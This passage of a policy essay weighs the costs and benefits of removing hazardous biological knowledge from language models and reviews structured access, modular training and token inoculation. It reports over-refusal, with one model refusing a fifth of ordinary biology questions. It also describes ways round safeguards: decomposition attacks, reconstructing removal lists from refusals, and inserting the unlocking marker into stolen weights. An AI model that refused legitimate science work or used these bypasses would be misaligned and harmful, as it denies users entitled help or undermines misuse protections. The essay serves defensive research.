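The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose averting each percentage point of M − R is worth 100 units, and one hazardous field contains three kinds of knowledge.

| Topic | M | R | Benefit of removal | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory science | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0 | 50 | Keep |
| Scattered published details, model can search | 2.0% | 1.7% | 30 | 20 | Remove |
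| Scattered published details, model can't search | 2.0% | 1.2% | 80 | 20 | Remove |
| Unpublished knowledge | 2.0% | 1.0% | 100 | 1 | Remove |

Introductory science stays in the model because any textbook can replace it. The scattered details are all in print too, but attackers still do worse without a model that has learned them. Although a search tool recovers 0.5 points of that 0.8-point advantage, removing the details is still worthwhile.

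Now suppose the scattered details are more useful to legitimate users, who would lose 40 in value if they were removed. The developer should then keep the details in the model that can search, where the benefit of removal is only 30, and remove them from the model that can't, where the benefit is still 80. The same published facts can therefore be worth removing from a model that people run offline but not from a hosted model with a good search tool.

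A literal version of the restriction removes only the unpublished knowledge, while topic-wide removal covers all three kinds. The table shows the total net benefit of each policy.

| Case | The restriction | Topic-wide removal | Topic-by-topic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details cost 20, model can search | 99 | 59 | 109 |
| Details cost 20, model can't search | 99 | 109 | 159 |
| Details cost 40, model can search | 99 | 39 | 99 |
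| Details cost 40, model can't search | 99 | 89 | 139 |

The topic-by-topic choice in the last column always scores at least as well as the others because it is made using the same numbers that score it, so the other two columns are more informative. When the model can search, the restriction does about as well as the topic-by-topic choice, and equally well if the details are also valuable. It does much worse when the model can't search. Topic-wide removal beats the restriction in only one of the four cases, and it always loses 50 units by removing introductory science, which brings no benefit.

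A looser restriction, which spares only what a novice can find, understand and assemble, would remove the scattered details in all four cases. Removing them is right in three of the cases. The restriction is wrong in the case where the model can search and legitimate users lose 40 from the removal, because it ignores that loss.

### Objections to the procedure

*The estimates are too uncertain.* Nobody could measure the success rates in this example directly. A trial would need about 32,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 2.0% from 1.7%, and about 3,900 in each to tell 2.0% from 1.2%. Researchers would have to measure easier intermediate tasks and extrapolate. The list of candidate topics is uncertain too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that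 most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A rough estimate is often enough, because the developer only needs to know which side of the break-even point a topic is on. The developer keeps introductory science unless M − R is above 0.5 points. If M − R for the scattered details could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 points, the benefit is between 10 and 60. At a cost of 20, the decision is then unclear, and further measurement is worthwhile. The simpler rules also depend on uncertain values of M − R. A developer who follows the restriction in effect assumes that M − R is negligible for everything in print, and one who removes whole topics assumes that it is large enough to outweigh the cost for everything in the field.

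One advantage of fixed rules is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can verify that a paper is in a public database, but it's much harder to dispute a company's claim that removing the paper would avert only 0.3 points. A company that wants to sell a strong biology model has an incentive to make that number small. It could limit the temptation by fixing H and C before anyone measures M − R, and by having outside assessors measure it.

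*Availability changes.* Websites disappear, new papers come out and search agents improve. Other companies' models can also change within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than before, while GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. The developer of a hosted model can repeat its estimates on a schedule. Someone who publishes weights has to estimate R over the whole time people will use the model. Suppose the model in the example has no search tool at release, but its developer expects users to attach one within a year. The benefit of removing the scattered details then falls from 80 to 30, which still exceeds the loss from removing them if that loss is 20, but not if it is 40.

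A list of targets would tell attackers where to look. This is a serious problem because the procedure ranks published facts by how much they help an attacker and how hard they are to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even their trial of novices creates an "attention hazard", and they omit operational detail. Marshall and colleagues reported that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme, but they withheld the theme's name. A developer could likewise publish its method, its broad categories and the total amount it removed, and show the list only to vetted reviewers. Fewer outsiders could then check the developer's estimates.

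An attacker might also reconstruct the list by asking the model many questions. Refusals make this easy because they show which topics are on it. A filtered model that answers badly reveals less, because the attacker can't easily tell a deliberate gap in its knowledge from an ordinary one.

*Small items can combine.* *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) discusses "decomposition attacks", in which someone splits a harmful request into a series of mundane questions. Scoring facts one at a time can miss this kind of danger. Suppose two published details each get a novice past the same obstacle. Removing only one averts nothing, because the other still works, so a developer who scores them separately keeps both. Removing both might lower the novice's success rate from 2.0% to 1.2%. The developer should therefore also score groups of facts that can replace one another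 or that people would use together.

Deciding on the groups takes expert knowledge. Wybitul suggests that experts break a dangerous activity into parts, such as procurement, technique and equipment, and judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something like this by listing precursors as well as weapons. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs. Removing any part would then impede harmless work too much, and a developer would instead have to control who can use the knowledge.

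### Letting some users keep the knowledge

Structured access changes the calculation by lowering C, the legitimate value lost. In the model that can search, removing the scattered details averts 30 units of harm but loses 40 units of legitimate value, so the developer should keep them. If vetted users could still get the knowledge and this preserved three-quarters of that value, the loss would fall to 10 units and removing the details for everyone else would be worthwhile. Even if attackers with stolen credentials undid a third of the benefit, removal would still avert 20 units of harm, more than the 10 units of value lost.

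Wybitul proposes a system that sorts a model's answers into categories and checks whether the user has the right credentials for each. A basic identity check costs less than $2 per user, while the riskiest categories might require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall unevenly, though, since a microbiology student might run into the check every day.

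If a model would otherwise refuse a request, verification can help legitimate users and can't make them worse off. It is harder to justify for questions that models now answer freely, because it links people's names to what they ask, and researchers in some countries can't get the certificates. Marshall and colleagues add that users may share credentials, and that verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intent. In computer security, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes blocking requests such as exploit development for most users and allowing them for authorised security testers and academics, with more logging. It warns that liability may make developers hesitate to grant this access without policymakers' approval.

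A developer can also move the knowledge to a separate database, such as the one for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer can then add, correct or delete documents without retraining the model, and can log every use. But the database would gather material that is now scattered across many sources, and a thief would get texts that experts had already selected.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a way to guard such a collection. Approved users bring their code to the data and work in an isolated environment, and only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. The proposal covers biological datasets, but a company could run a model and its database under similar rules. This setup would be slow for a scientist who wants a quick answer.

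The store can also be part of the model itself. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive field. If E₁ is the large core block and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules, the layer computes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it's off. In their main experiment, the virology module always learned from virology text, while the shared parts of the network learned from it only half the time. On a fifth of the ordinary text, a randomly chosen module was also active, so that the model would work well whether its modules were on or off.

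They tested this on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, in models with 800 million weights. Switching off a module reduced ability in its field about as much as filtering would have, and the method needed one training run instead of five. It also worked better when labels were missing. When only half the training text had labels, the model with its modules off predicted text from the excluded fields as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. That difference would matter a lot to a developer with an imperfect list of hazardous documents.

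Scaling tests went up to only 5 billion weights, which is still small, and Roland and colleagues haven't tested how chat training affects such a model. Each module also covers an entire field, so the experiments don't show whether a module could hold just the scattered details and leave introductory virology in the core. The design would still help with measurement, because switching a module on and off gives researchers the matched pair of models that the three-group trial needs.

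*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a related design in which private modules run only when a trusted system outside the model authorises the request. The prompt cannot override this requirement, and a missing or malformed authorisation counts as a refusal. This guarantees that the private modules stay off without valid authorisation, but the public part of the model could still have learned the same facts elsewhere. Search tools need their own authorisation.

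### Token inoculation

*Token inoculation*, which appeared in July 2026, leaves the knowledge in the ordinary weights and tries to make the model use it only after a special marker. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model needs to know a hazardous answer in order to refuse the right questions. The method starts with a model that has already had chat training:

1. Score every sentence in a sample of the WMDP biology forget set by whether its wording is closer to that of laboratory manipulation or of clinical medicine. Put the marker before sentences above a threshold, which in the main experiment was 40.5% of them.
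2. Train the model further on these documents, mixed with Wikipedia text.
3. Fine-tune it on 2,000 hazardous questions whose answers follow the marker, on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker, and on about 7,000 ordinary examples.
4. Serve the model without the marker, so that it refuses.

On Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, WMDP biology accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A weighted average over biology, virology and non-science subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. RMU lowered the WMDP score to 22.9% and the average to 72.7%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP score to 1.9% but also cut the average to 47.9%.

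Losses were again larger than the average on subjects close to the target. In a separate chat-format test, accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, and the model refused a fifth of the questions. Accuracy on virology fell from 53.6% to 45.2%, while accuracy on non-science subjects rose by about 10 points.

Some of this over-refusal may come from the scoring in step 1, which relies on keywords. In an article about inherited immune disorders, the scoring flagged a sentence about which immune cells control a common viral infection. That is ordinary medicine, and a developer who chose targets by this score would treat a lot of harmless text as hazardous.

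When Lee and colleagues removed the answer choices and had the model write its own answers, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. The RMU model refused almost none and mostly gave wrong answers. An unlearned model's low accuracy doesn't guarantee that its answers are harmless, because a wrong answer can still contain useful details. At least one of three language-model judges found actionable hazardous information in 13.8% of RMU's answers, compared with 6.9% for token inoculation and 3.5% for ordinary refusal training.

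If the company's own software inserts the marker at the start of the answer, most of the knowledge comes back. WMDP accuracy returned to 80.4% and virology to 53.6%. A company could do this for vetted users to provide structured access with a single model. Typing the marker into a question didn't bring the knowledge back for ordinary users, and the model refused slightly more often.

However, this method leaves the knowledge in the model, so its protection depends on the model's refusal. If attackers get around the refusal a quarter of the time, the method averts about three-quarters as much risk as removal would. In the worked example, that is 60 units instead of 80 for the scattered details in a model that can't search. The marker would still be the better choice if it lowered the cost from 40 to 10. If the weights are published or stolen, attackers can insert the marker themselves. Lee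 and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model and say that an open release would need further defences that act on the weights.
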